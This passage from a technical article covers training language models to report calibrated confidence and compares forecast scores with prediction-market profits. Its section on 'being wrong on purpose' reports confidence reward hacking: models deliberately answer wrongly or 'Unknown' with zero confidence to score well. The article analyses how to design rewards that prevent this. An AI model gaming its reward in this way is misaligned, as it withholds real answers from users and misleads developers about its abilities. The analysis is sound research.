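RLCR cut the ECE from 0.37 to 0.03 while lowering accuracy by less than one percentage point. Most of this improvement came from lowering the general level of confidence. A model that assigned 62% confidence to every answer would have had an ECE of zero and a Brier score of about 0.235, only slightly worse than RLCR's 0.21. Still, the AUROC of 0.69 shows that the model had also learned, to some extent, to assign higher confidence to its correct answers than to its incorrect ones.

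The result on unfamiliar tasks is much weaker. The ECE of 0.21 is less than half that of the correctness-only model, whose calibration on these tasks got worse with training. But the error is still too large for a user to rely on the stated percentages as given. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that error outside the training domain is often high in absolute terms.

Results in mathematics were similar. After training on 15,000 problems, RLCR had an ECE of 0.10, compared with 0.26 when only correctness was rewarded, at almost the same accuracy. On unfamiliar tasks, its ECE was 0.25, compared with 0.49. A variant first trained on 500 written examples of reasoning about uncertainty had lower ECEs (0.08 and 0.18), but its accuracy on unfamiliar tasks was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for plain RLCR. Damani and colleagues suspect that the preliminary training caused the model to lose some of its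 earlier knowledge.

RLCR also differs from ordinary training in its prompt, which tells the model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence. Adding that analysis to the correctness-only model lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. Removing the analysis from the RLCR model raised its ECE from 0.03 to 0.09. Most of the gain therefore came from the reward, and the RLCR model kept much of that gain even when it wrote less than half as much text.

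Another check is to ask a model the same question several times and add up its confidence in the different answers. The total should be at most 100%, because only one of several conflicting answers can be right. On HotpotQA, the RLCR model's totals were close to 100%. On unfamiliar questions they were often higher, though less so than for the correctness-only model.

### Being wrong on purpose

Training on the Brier score alone, with no reward for correctness, gives a model an incentive to answer wrongly. A wrong answer with a confidence of 0% has a perfect Brier score, and a model can easily produce one even when it can't produce an answer that is certain to be right. Tan and colleagues call it confidence reward hacking when a model gets a good calibration score by answering wrongly, or not answering at all, and accurately reporting that it has no chance of being right.

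The weight on the Brier score decides whether this pays. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer minus k times the Brier score. With honest confidence, the model expects

$$p-k\,p(1-p).$$

With k = 1 this is p², as in RLCR. With k = 2 it is p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below one half. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0 under any weight, so an honest attempt has to earn more than 0 to be the better choice.

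| Chance of being right | Brier score alone | Correctness, Brier weight 1 | Correctness, Brier weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.16 | 0.04 | −0.12 |
| 40% | −0.24 | 0.16 | −0.08 |
| 60% | −0.24 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| 90% | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.72 |

If the reward is the Brier score alone, a model that isn't certain of its answer can expect a higher reward from giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. If the reward is correctness plus the Brier score with weight 2, this holds only when the model's chance of being right is below 50%. With the log score at weight 1 in place of the Brier score, the threshold is about 65%.

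Tan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B, a still smaller model, under each of these rewards. They used two collections of mathematics problems, BigMath and DeepMath, as well as the HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs. These are some of the resulting accuracies:

| Reward | BigMath, easy | BigMath, hard | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 95.4% | 32.3% | 62.7% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
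| Correctness, Brier weight 1 | 95.3% | 31.2% | 63.2% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
| Correctness, Brier weight 2 | 95.3% | 31.9% | 53.0% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Correctness, log weight 1 | 93.9% | 27.5% | 20.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Brier score alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Log score alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Training on either score alone drove accuracy to practically zero everywhere, and some of the trained models answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. With a Brier weight of 2, the model lost about a sixth of its accuracy on easy HotpotQA questions and more than half on hard ones, as one would expect if it were giving up on questions it was likely to get wrong.

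The theory doesn't predict everything in the table. Under Brier weight 2, the model should also have given up on most hard BigMath problems, yet its accuracy there barely changed. On DeepMath it gave up even on easy problems, about half of which it could have solved. Perhaps its chance of solving them was below one half early in training, and once it stopped attempting them, it no longer produced the right answers that would have received a higher reward. Tan and colleagues leave exactly when hacking occurs to future work.

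### What makes a reward safe

Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer with confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. Tan and colleagues prove that a reward is safe from this kind of hacking if it meets two conditions. The first is properness, in the form of a shared non-negative weighting of thresholds behind f and g. The second is that, at the lowest confidence, a right answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one:

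$$f(0)\ge g(0).$$

Checking the lowest confidence is enough because f rises with confidence and g falls, so the advantage of being right, f − g, is smallest at zero. If it isn't negative there, it isn't negative at any higher confidence. When the model reports honestly, f(p) − g(p) is also the rate at which its expected reward changes as its chance p of being right increases, so an answer that is more likely to be right can never lower the expected reward.

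For correctness minus k times the Brier score, f(0) is 1 − k and g(0) is 0, so the condition holds only if k is at most 1. RLCR uses k = 1, the largest safe weight. The Brier score alone fails the condition because f(0) is −1. The log score fails it at any weight because a right answer with zero confidence has an infinitely bad score.

Clipping makes the log score finite, but that isn't enough if its weight is large. Suppose the scorer limits confidence to between ε and 1 − ε, and adds the log score to the correctness reward with weight k. The second condition then becomes

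$$k\,\ln\frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon}\le 1.$$

If stated confidence is limited to between about 0.5% and 99.5%, the weight can be at most 0.19. A weight of 1 would require limits of 27% and 73%, which would make most stated confidences meaningless. Tan and colleagues tested the weight of 0.19 and found no sign of hacking. Accuracy on easy DeepMath problems was 53.3%, about the same as with a reward for correctness alone.

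A reward can also be safe in this sense and still train badly. The Brier-Log Hybrid, the formula behind the BAS score, meets both conditions, but accuracy on easy DeepMath problems fell to 33.1% when it was used as the reward. Tan and colleagues describe accuracy under their safe rewards as largely similar to accuracy under a reward for correctness alone, which is true of most of their results but not this one. The conditions assume a learner that maximises the reward perfectly, and a small model with limited training may not reach that maximum.

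How a reward weighted the thresholds also affected whether models erred toward overconfidence or underconfidence. In theory, perfect calibration is the best policy under every strictly proper reward, but in practice, rewards that put more weight on high thresholds, where overconfidence is penalized most, tended to produce less overconfident models. The main exception was Qwen 3 4B on DeepMath, where it often failed to follow the required format. A developer who knows that overconfidence is more harmful than underconfidence could use such a reward, though the hybrid's loss of accuracy is a reason for caution.

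### Settling the answer before training the confidence

Fixing the model's answer before rewarding its confidence can also prevent hacking. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) had a model answer a question and then treated that answer as fixed. The model next stated its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10, and training rewarded only this number, using a log score that treats 0 as 0.1% and 10 as 99.9%. A wrong answer with zero confidence still scores nearly perfectly, but the model can't choose to be wrong because it has already answered.

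Training Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, lowered the ECE from 0.346 to 0.023 and raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.86, while accuracy stayed at 63.1%. Before training, the model mostly gave confidences of 8 or above, and afterwards it used much more of the scale. A separate classifier that read the model's internal activations had a slightly lower ECE (0.019) but also a lower AUROC (0.82).

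The gains were smaller for some other models. With training, ECE fell from 0.533 to 0.148 for Qwen 2.5 3B and from 0.321 to 0.092 for Gemma 2 9B. The improvement also carried over unevenly to other subjects. The ECE of the Llama model trained on trivia fell from 0.448 to 0.115 on medical questions but didn't improve on common-sense questions (0.282 before and 0.293 after). Its AUROC on the common-sense questions did rise, from 0.54 to 0.64, which means its confidence became somewhat better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

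The coarse scale limits what such a model can express. Under this log score, it should say 10 only if its chance of being right is above about 98%, because a wrong answer with a 10 is penalized so heavily. A 9 is the best report for any chance between about 85% and 98%. Someone who reads a 9 as exactly 90% could therefore find the model underconfident even if its reports maximize its expected reward.

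Bani-Harouni and colleagues explain their reward by analogy to a betting game, in which high confidence is a large bet. The prompt mentions no bets or coins, and the model only receives instructions for stating its confidence. The results therefore don't show whether a model learns better when the prompt describes the task as gambling.

### Forecasting events that the model can't influence

A pure Brier or log reward is harmless if the forecaster has no influence on the outcome. The expected Brier reward is −(q − p)² − p(1 − p). A model that answers its own question can improve the second term by making p zero, which produces hacking. A model that forecasts an election or another model's recorded answer can't change p, so it can earn more with what it knows only by bringing q closer to p. The forecasters in Todasco's proposed follow-up would be in this position, as long as they couldn't influence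 the answering models or choose which questions to forecast.

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model with minus the Brier score as its reward. The questions came from Polymarket, a website where people bet real money on events, and from a much larger set that a program had generated. For each question, the model saw news headlines from before the forecast date and stated a probability. Turtel and colleagues presented the questions in chronological order and used each only once, because a model that sees a question again can learn the outcome instead of learning to forecast.

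They tested the result on 1,265 later Polymarket questions. The model they report on most averages seven forecasts per question.

| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| After training, average of seven forecasts | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

The trained model had a better Brier score than o1, a much larger model that was among the strongest when the experiment began, but was still far behind the market. The ECE fell by about a third, but the 95% confidence interval for the trained model's ECE runs from 0.041 to 0.082, so the improvement in calibration is less certain than that in the Brier score.

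Turtel and colleagues also calculated how much trading on the forecasts would have earned. For each question, an imaginary trader bought one share of whichever side was underpriced according to the model's forecast, and paid one cent above the market price to cover costs. The trained model's forecasts would have made $52 on purchases of $433, compared with $39 for o1's. The $13 difference could easily be luck. If the two models' forecasts led to opposite bets on a fifth of the questions, the difference would have a standard error of about $12.

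Later projects train models to find the evidence as well. In Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, the model searches a collection of dated news articles, reads some of them, and forecasts the same event on several dates before the outcome is known. Each forecast earns minus its own Brier score, plus small penalties for formatting errors. On the questions from one benchmark, the Brier score of GLM-4.5-Air fell from 0.731 to 0.626. (Many questions had more than two possible outcomes, and the score adds up the errors for all of them, so these values aren't comparable with those above. Giving every outcome the same probability would have scored 0.771.)

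Ye and colleagues split the shortfall from a perfect forecast into an information gap, which is what the model loses by not finding the relevant evidence, and a reporting gap, which is what it loses by stating the wrong probability for the evidence it has. A proper score rewards a model for closing either gap. Rewarding the search for evidence is useful, because a model that finds better evidence brings its probabilities closer to 0% or 100% by learning more about the event, without changing the event itself. But a better score after training may reflect better searching rather than better calibration. Ye and colleagues swapped the evidence that the trained and untrained models had found, and concluded that both gaps had narrowed.

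The Brier score seems to be the more common reward for real events. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) uses one minus the Brier score to train a similar searching agent. One reason it gives is that the score is bounded, so a single surprising outcome disturbs training less. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes an earlier project that trained a 120-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 past questions with a Brier reward and notably improved its forecasts. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues found that the log score can also work for news questions.

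### When the training algorithm causes overconfidence

A safe and proper reward can still produce a badly calibrated model, because the training algorithm may change the reward before using it. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular algorithm, has the model answer each question several times, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Subtracting the average is harmless, but the division removes the information that makes a proper score work, because it puts easy and hard questions on the same scale, which can help in mathematics.

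Suppose an event has a 70% chance and the model's forecasts all lie close to 70%. A forecast one percentage point above the group's average earns 0.006 more than average under the Brier score if the event happens, and 0.014 less if it doesn't. The loss is larger but less frequent, so the gain and loss cancel on average (0.7 × 0.006 = 0.3 × 0.014). Training therefore leaves the forecasts at the correct value of 70%.

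Now divide by the standard deviation. The rewards in the group are more spread out when the event fails to happen, in the same ratio of 14 to 6, so after the division the gain and the loss are equal. The higher forecast wins 70% of the time and loses the same amount 30% of the time, and training pushes the forecasts up. The same thing happens at 80% and at 95%. For forecasts q that lie close together, the average push is proportional to

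$$p\cdot\frac{2(1-q)}{2(1-q)}-(1-p)\cdot\frac{2q}{2q}=2p-1,$$

which no longer depends on q at all. The division has turned the Brier score back into an even-odds bet. The log score suffers the same fate, because its slopes cancel in the same way.

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found this effect when training with the log score. They first used a minimal artificial model that learned the chances of 20 kinds of event and could give probabilities from 1% to 99%. With the division, it ended up giving 99% for every kind of event with a chance above one half and 1% for every other kind. Without the division, it was almost perfectly calibrated. They then trained Qwen3-4B to predict the results of real experiments in which biologists had turned down one gene and measured whether this strongly affected the cell.

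| Algorithm | ECE, artificial events | ECE, gene experiments | Accuracy, gene experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 68% |
| PPO, another common algorithm | 0.005 | 0.038 | 67% |

Accuracy hardly differs between the rows, because rounding 70% up to 99% doesn't change which outcome gets the higher probability. A developer who monitored only accuracy would miss the problem.

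Bereket and Leskovec also analysed the Brier score and found the same bias, but they didn't train a model with it. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues did. With ordinary GRPO, 39.3% of their model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, many of them at exactly 0 or 1. In one case, the model gave a 0% chance that Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" twenty times at a press event, though it had written in its reasoning only that this was extremely unlikely. When they removed the division from GRPO, 7.9% of forecasts were that extreme. But that model sometimes switched between English and Chinese or wrote gibberish, so they added penalties for unreadable text.

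The division can cause errors other than overconfidence. Ye and colleagues show that, with more than two outcomes, it gives extra weight to those for which the rewards happen to vary little within the group. Depending on the forecasts, this can exaggerate the probabilities, flatten them, or move probability from one outcome to another. In their experiments, the division worsened the scores but left the accuracy of the most likely outcome largely unchanged. A developer can avoid these errors by leaving the division out, as Tan and colleagues also did.

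### Noisy outcomes and damaged reasoning

A single outcome is also weak evidence about whether a probability was right. If a team with a 70% chance of winning loses, training rewards the lowest forecasts, even though the loss doesn't show that 70% was wrong. These errors average out over many questions, but until then they add noise to the training of the whole response, including the reasoning that led to the forecast.

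Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to estimate each team's chance of winning during American football games. Rewarding the model by the actual result failed, which they blame on noise in the results and on training updates that corrupted the model's written reasoning. They instead used the share of past games that teams had won from a similar situation, which is a much steadier target.

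They also used two methods to avoid training on the reasoning. In the first, the model stated the probability directly, without any reasoning. In the second, called masking the gradient, the model reasoned first, but the algorithm adjusted the weights using only the part of the response containing the forecast. Masking kept the reasoning coherent, and the forecast followed from it. With direct forecasts, the model became as well calibrated as the betting market.

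However, a simple table of past results reached the same Brier score as the trained model, so the model may have learned little more than what the table contains. Singh and colleagues attribute the market's small remaining advantage to live information from the game that neither the model nor the table had. Turtel and colleagues improved their forecaster by training only on single outcomes, so a single outcome isn't always too noisy to train on.

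Noise would be much easier to reduce in a version of Todasco's test than in forecasting elections, which can't be rerun. An experimenter can ask Claude 3 Haiku the same question twenty times and use the share of right answers as the target. If Haiku has a 70% chance of answering a question correctly, a single answer has a standard deviation of 46 percentage points, and the average of twenty answers has a standard deviation of 10 points. The forecaster would then learn to predict how often Haiku gets the question right, which is the probability it needs for any single answer.

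### Showing coins while the score sets the reward

A developer could combine this kind of training with Todasco's coins by showing the coins in the prompt and leaving them out of the reward. After each round, the prompt would show which answers were right and how many coins the forecaster had gained, at the fixed payment for each forecast. The training program would calculate minus the Brier score for each forecast and adjust the weights using only that number.

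This separation avoids most of the problems with paying in coins. A forecaster with five million coins and one that is nearly broke would get the same reward for the same forecast, so becoming more cautious or reckless as the balance changes would lower the reward, and training should tend to remove the habit. The developer can check by showing the trained model identical questions and past results with different balances. If its percentages change, the balance is still influencing its forecasts.

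The reward for each forecast should be that forecast's score alone, even though earlier rounds remain in the conversation. One version of Ye and colleagues' system works this way. The model carries a notebook of its beliefs from one date to the next, and the algorithm rewards each date's forecast separately. A coin balance could replace the notebook, though it would hold much less information. Using the final balance as the reward would be riskier, especially with a compounding bankroll, which favours exaggeration.

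To find out whether the coins help, the developer would need at least two training runs with the same questions and the same reward. One run would show the model outcomes and coins, and the other would show only outcomes. Both trained models should then make forecasts about new answering models, with and without a balance in the prompt, because a model trained with coins might depend on seeing them. None of the training studies described here reports such an experiment, so there is no evidence yet that a visible balance helps or harms training.

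Both prompts should give the forecaster the same role, as in the version without training. Bani-Harouni and colleagues noticed that a role such as "expert" changed the confidence a model stated, so they kept their own prompt neutral.

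## When forecast scores and market profits disagree

Contracts on prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket are like the $1 tickets behind the Brier score, and a price of 60 cents works roughly like a forecast of 60%. Turtel and colleagues used such prices to calculate what a trader would have earned from their model's forecasts, and some newer benchmarks rank models mainly by profit. Better forecasts tend to earn more, but a model can lose money despite a good score or make money despite a bad one.

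### Equal scores, opposite profits

Suppose a contract costs 60 cents and pays $1 if an event happens, and the event has a 70% chance. One forecaster says 55% and another says 85%. Both are off by 15 points, so both have an expected Brier score of 0.15² + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.2325. But 55% is below the market price, so a trader who believes it buys the opposite contract for 40 cents. That contract pays off 30% of the time, so the trader loses 10 cents on average. A trader who believes 85% buys the original contract and gains 10 cents on average.

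The Brier score adds up the results from tickets at every price, but the market sells only a 60-cent ticket, so forecasts of 61% and 99% lead to the same purchase and the same profit. If the price had been 50 cents, the forecasts of 55% and 85% would both have earned 20 cents. A forecaster that agrees with the price earns nothing, even if it is perfectly calibrated.

Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, give a formula that connects the two measures. Let m be the price, and suppose the trader buys 2(q − m) shares, where a negative number means shares of the opposite contract. Before trading costs, the expected profit is

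$$2(q-m)(p-m)=\left[(m-p)^2-(q-p)^2\right]+(q-m)^2.$$

The part in brackets is the forecaster's advantage over the market in expected Brier score. The last term measures how far the forecast is from the price and is never negative.

| Forecast | Expected Brier score | Profit on one share | Advantage over market | Distance term | Profit on 2(q − m) shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.2325 | −0.10 | −0.0125 | 0.0025 | −0.01 |
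| 60% | 0.2200 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.2100 | 0.10 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.02 |
| 85% | 0.2325 | 0.10 | −0.0125 | 0.0625 | 0.05 |

The forecaster that says 85% is less accurate than the market but still makes money. It earns more than the honest forecaster because it buys half a share instead of a fifth. This kind of profit would therefore be a bad basis for paying coins or rewarding training. The part in brackets is safe to use, since it has the same form as the coin payment with a reference forecast.

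### Prophet Arena's two rankings

Prophet Arena is a live benchmark that takes its questions from prediction markets. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) uses it to test 23 models on 1,367 events, about three quarters of them in sports. Every model got the same news and the current market prices, then stated a probability for each contract. The paper leaves out forecasts from the last three hours before an event's outcome was known, when breaking news gives the market an advantage.

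The Brier ranking averages the squared errors over the contracts within each event, then over events. The return ranking uses the average payout from betting $1 on each contract, choosing the side with the higher expected payout per dollar according to the forecast. A result of 1 means breaking even. In the earlier example, each dollar would pay back 75 cents on average with the 55% forecast and $1.17 with the 85% forecast.

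| Forecaster | Brier score (rank) | ECE (rank) | Average return (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 (1) | 0.042 (2) | 0.943 (1) |
| Grok-4 | 0.189 (2) | 0.043 (3) | 0.864 (4) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 (3) | 0.041 (1) | 0.909 (2) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 (4) | 0.067 (5) | 0.883 (3) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 (5) | 0.060 (4) | 0.805 (5) |
| Market prices | 0.187 | 0.069 | 0.899 |

GPT-5 had the best Brier score and the best return of these five models, but it still lost almost six cents per dollar. The same model also came last on both measures, while Grok-4 fell from second on the Brier score to fourth on return. That drop could easily be chance, because the 95% confidence interval for Claude's return runs from about 0.81 to 1.01.

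Only GPT-5 and Claude beat the market on return, although Yang and colleagues write that the leading proprietary models consistently beat it on both calibration and return. The market's return of 0.899 is also an odd benchmark, because repeating the market price gives no reason to prefer either side of a bet. The paper's rule breaks ties by buying the "yes" contract, so 0.899 is presumably the return from buying "yes" every time.

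The two rankings also weight events differently. A championship with thirty teams counts as one event in the Brier ranking and as thirty bets in the return ranking. The 1,367 events had 72,136 contracts in total, so events with many contracts could dominate the returns.

Even with equal weights, a better forecaster can earn less. Li (2025), in *How We Score & Rank LLMs in Prediction Markets*, imagines a model that is much better than its rival at forecasting sports and slightly worse at finance. The first model has the better Brier score overall. But if sports prices are accurate, its skill there earns little, and the rival makes more money from the less accurate finance prices.

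### What the bet-sizing rule adds

A trader also has to decide how much to bet, which the forecasts alone don't determine. Suppose ten contracts each cost 50 cents and pay $1 if the event happens. Nine of the events have a 55% chance, and the forecaster says 49%. The tenth has an 80% chance, and the forecaster says 80%. The forecaster's expected Brier score, averaged over the ten questions, is better than the market's by 0.008. But if it buys one share of the side it favors on each question, it loses an expected 5 cents on each of the nine and gains 30 cents on the tenth, for a total expected loss of 15 cents. If it instead buys 2|q − m| shares, where q is its forecast and m is the market price, it loses an expected 0.1 cents on each of the nine and gains 18 cents on the tenth.

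Gu and colleagues prove that this second rule turns any advantage in expected Brier score into an expected profit, as long as trading costs are small. Essentially no other kind of rule can guarantee this for the Brier score when questions have more than two possible outcomes. They then simulated bets under several rules, using 94,453 real forecasts from 18 combinations of model and prompt. The simulations used actual buying and selling prices but assumed that the bets didn't move those prices.

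Under the proportional rule, Brier scores and profits agreed for most models. Five of the 18 combinations had better Brier scores than the market, and all five made clear profits. Of the other 13, only GPT-5.5 with one of its prompts made a clear profit, earning 16.8% (95% confidence interval 2.3% to 33.3%). That return is the sum of −15.4 points from its accuracy relative to the market and +32.2 points from its distance from the market's prices.

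Changing the stakes made a much larger difference. With proportional stakes, Claude Fable 5's forecasts earned 29%, but with equal stakes they earned about 2%. Under a compounding Kelly rule that allowed borrowing, the same forecasts lost everything, while GPT-5.6 Sol's made more than 1,200%. Yet the two models beat the market's Brier score by almost the same amount. A profit figure therefore means little unless readers know how the stakes were chosen.

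### PolyBench and its confidence-weighted return

Cheng, Liu and Long (2026) set the stake in *PolyBench* according to the model's stated confidence. They recorded prices, order books and news for Polymarket contracts between 6 and 12 February 2026, and collected 36,165 predictions from seven models. A model could either skip a question or pick an outcome and state its confidence. The program discarded picks with confidence below 60%.

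The program set each bet by multiplying the model's confidence by a fixed amount, usually $10, so a confidence of 80% meant a bet of $8. It bought shares at the prices on offer. The confidence-weighted return is the total profit divided by the total invested. The last column below shows each model's average confidence minus its accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Confidence-weighted return | Overconfidence |
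|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 62.1% | 85.9% | 17.6% | 24 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.0% | 85.5% | 6.2% | 11 points |
| Trinity Large | 42.7% | 87.1% | −9.2% | 44 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 53.5% | 83.8% | −11.4% | 30 points |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 59.1% | 86.2% | −12.1% | 27 points |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 58.0% | 83.6% | −17.8% | 26 points |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 42.6% | 80.8% | −25.2% | 38 points |

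Only two models made money, and the more profitable one was less well calibrated than the other. Trinity Large was the most overconfident model but had the third-best return.

Cheng and colleagues' measure doesn't reward honest confidence, although they say it rewards good risk calibration. Because the measure divides by the amount invested, a model that gives 65% confidence on every bet gets almost the same return as one that gives 95%. A model can raise its return by giving 100% confidence on the bets with the highest expected return per dollar and skipping the rest.

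Suppose one contract costs 95 cents and has a 96% chance of paying off, while another costs 10 cents and has a 20% chance. A model that reports these probabilities bets only on the first contract, because 20% is below the cutoff, and its expected return is about 1%. If it reports 100% for the second contract instead, its expected return rises to about 52%. The second contract is underpriced, but the model can buy it only by overstating the probability that it pays off.

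All seven models earned more, or lost less, with confidence-weighted stakes than with equal ones. Cheng and colleagues take this as a sign that the models tend to be more confident when they are right. That is plausible, though models probably also state higher confidence for expensive contracts, which usually lose a smaller share of the stake. A Brier score would have tested the confidences directly. Cheng and colleagues left it out because they saw no reliable reference probabilities for these markets, but it needs only the forecast and the outcome.

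The profits may also have depended on which prices were wrong. Three of the models stated similar confidence on every subject but did well in politics and very badly in cryptocurrency. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) finds that prices for political events are often too close to 50%. If so, an overconfident model can make money by buying the favourites, because its errors happen to be in the opposite direction to the market's.

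### A few good weeks

Both of PolyBench's winners could have been lucky. The benchmark reports the average return per trade divided by its standard deviation, which was only 0.02 for MiMo and 0.01 for Gemini. Even with 5,100 independent trades, their average returns would be only about 1.4 and 0.7 standard errors above zero. Some of the gains came from single bets that returned over 1,000%, on contracts that cost less than about 9 cents.

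Cheap contracts make large profits from luck common. A trader who puts $1 on each of fifty 10-cent contracts, all fairly priced, has a 12% chance of a profit of 60% or more. If seven such traders bet on different events, there is a 60% chance that at least one does this well.

Gu and colleagues also traded with real money. Over 26 days in April and May 2026, Gemini 3 turned $200 into $361 on Kalshi, a gain of 80%. Without the three best and three worst trades, the gain was 24%. They present this only as a test of whether their rule still works despite fees and thin markets, and 129 markets are too few to show much more than that.

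*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March. Each lost between 16.0% and 30.8%. The same models lost an average of 1.1% on Polymarket, where they started on 9 February and could choose from all the exchange's markets instead of a fixed list. A newer model that declined every trade during a three-day trial on Kalshi lost nothing. The models' calibration can hardly explain why they lost so much more on Kalshi than on Polymarket, although the paper describes profit as "calibration against the crowd".

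*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) reports similar differences between contests in the 2024 US elections. In the national presidential race, ranking forecasters by profit or by Brier score gave the same order. A trader who believed Polymarket's prices and bet against Kalshi's would have made 73 cents per dollar on that race but lost money on the races for governor.

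In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reported a startup founder's claim that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. A trader with no advantage, betting at fair prices without borrowing, has at most about a 1 in 57,000 chance of doing that. If the claim is true, luck is an unlikely explanation unless very many others tried. But the AI could have made the money by reacting quickly to news or exploiting badly priced contracts, neither of which requires calibrated probabilities.

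### Where models stand on forecasting benchmarks

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares models with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events. Epoch AI explains that some of its questions come from prediction markets and others from databases of economic and political statistics. Since March 2026 its main measure has been a Brier Index, adjusted for the difficulty of the questions. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives the basic formula as

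$$100\times\left(1-\sqrt{\text{average Brier score}}\right).$$

A forecaster that always says 50% scores 50, and a perfect one scores 100. Taking the square root of the average squared error doesn't change the ranking. Taking the square root for each question before averaging would replace the squared error with |q − y|, which is not a proper score because the best report would then be 0% or 100%.

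In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best of these came from Cassi AI, and others came from xAI and Google DeepMind. At about that time, Lightning Rod, an AI company, noted that the superforecasters' median still ranked first, with an index of 69.3. It added that the human forecasts date from 2024 and concern different questions, so the comparison depends on the adjustment for difficulty. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, stresses in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* the superforecasters' lead on market questions, which was 80.3 to 75.8 after the change of measure in March.

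Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs tournaments in which people and models answer the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = .935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20.03 points. Four of the professionals still beat every bot individually.

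Most of the strongest systems are specialised ones that search for evidence and combine several forecasts. In November 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* put general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind them. These rankings measure overall accuracy. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) warns that a good Brier score doesn't show whether a system's probabilities are well calibrated.

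### How to report both

Which number to use depends on what one wants to know:

| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| Do the stated probabilities match how often events happen? | Reliability term, next to the Brier score and resolution |
| How good are the forecasts overall? | Brier score |
| Are the forecasts more accurate than the market's? | Difference from the market's Brier score on the same questions |
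| Would betting on the forecasts have made money? | Profit after costs, under a stated betting rule |

Profit can at most supplement forecast scores in a test of whether a model has learned to calibrate. It can rise without better calibration if the market gets worse, the model finds better evidence, or the trader changes the stakes.

Profit can still be a sensitive test of whether a forecaster is on the right side of the price. If the price is 60 cents and the forecaster correctly says 70%, its profit on one share per question reaches two standard errors after about 84 independent questions. Its advantage in Brier score takes about 336 questions to reach the same threshold. But a forecaster that said 99% every time would earn the same profit. Real advantages are often small. *Foresight Arena* (2026) predicts a Brier advantage of only 0.01 to 0.03 over a busy, nearly calibrated market.

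The experimenter should calculate the forecast score and the profit from the same forecasts, using market prices recorded at the time of each forecast. If a model can skip questions, the experimenter should still ask for a probability on every one, because a score based only on the bets it chose could hide its worst forecasts. The experimenter should also report whether the model saw the market price, because in Prophet Arena a model could have taken second place among the five in the table by copying that price.

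The experimenter should choose the betting rule before seeing any outcomes, and report both its return and the return from equal stakes. Confidence intervals should come from a bootstrap that resamples whole events. To compare two models, the analyst can resample the differences between their scores on questions that both answered, as *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) does for 3,000 Polymarket questions. It also helps to report the return without the few best and worst trades, which shows whether the profit came from a handful of bets.
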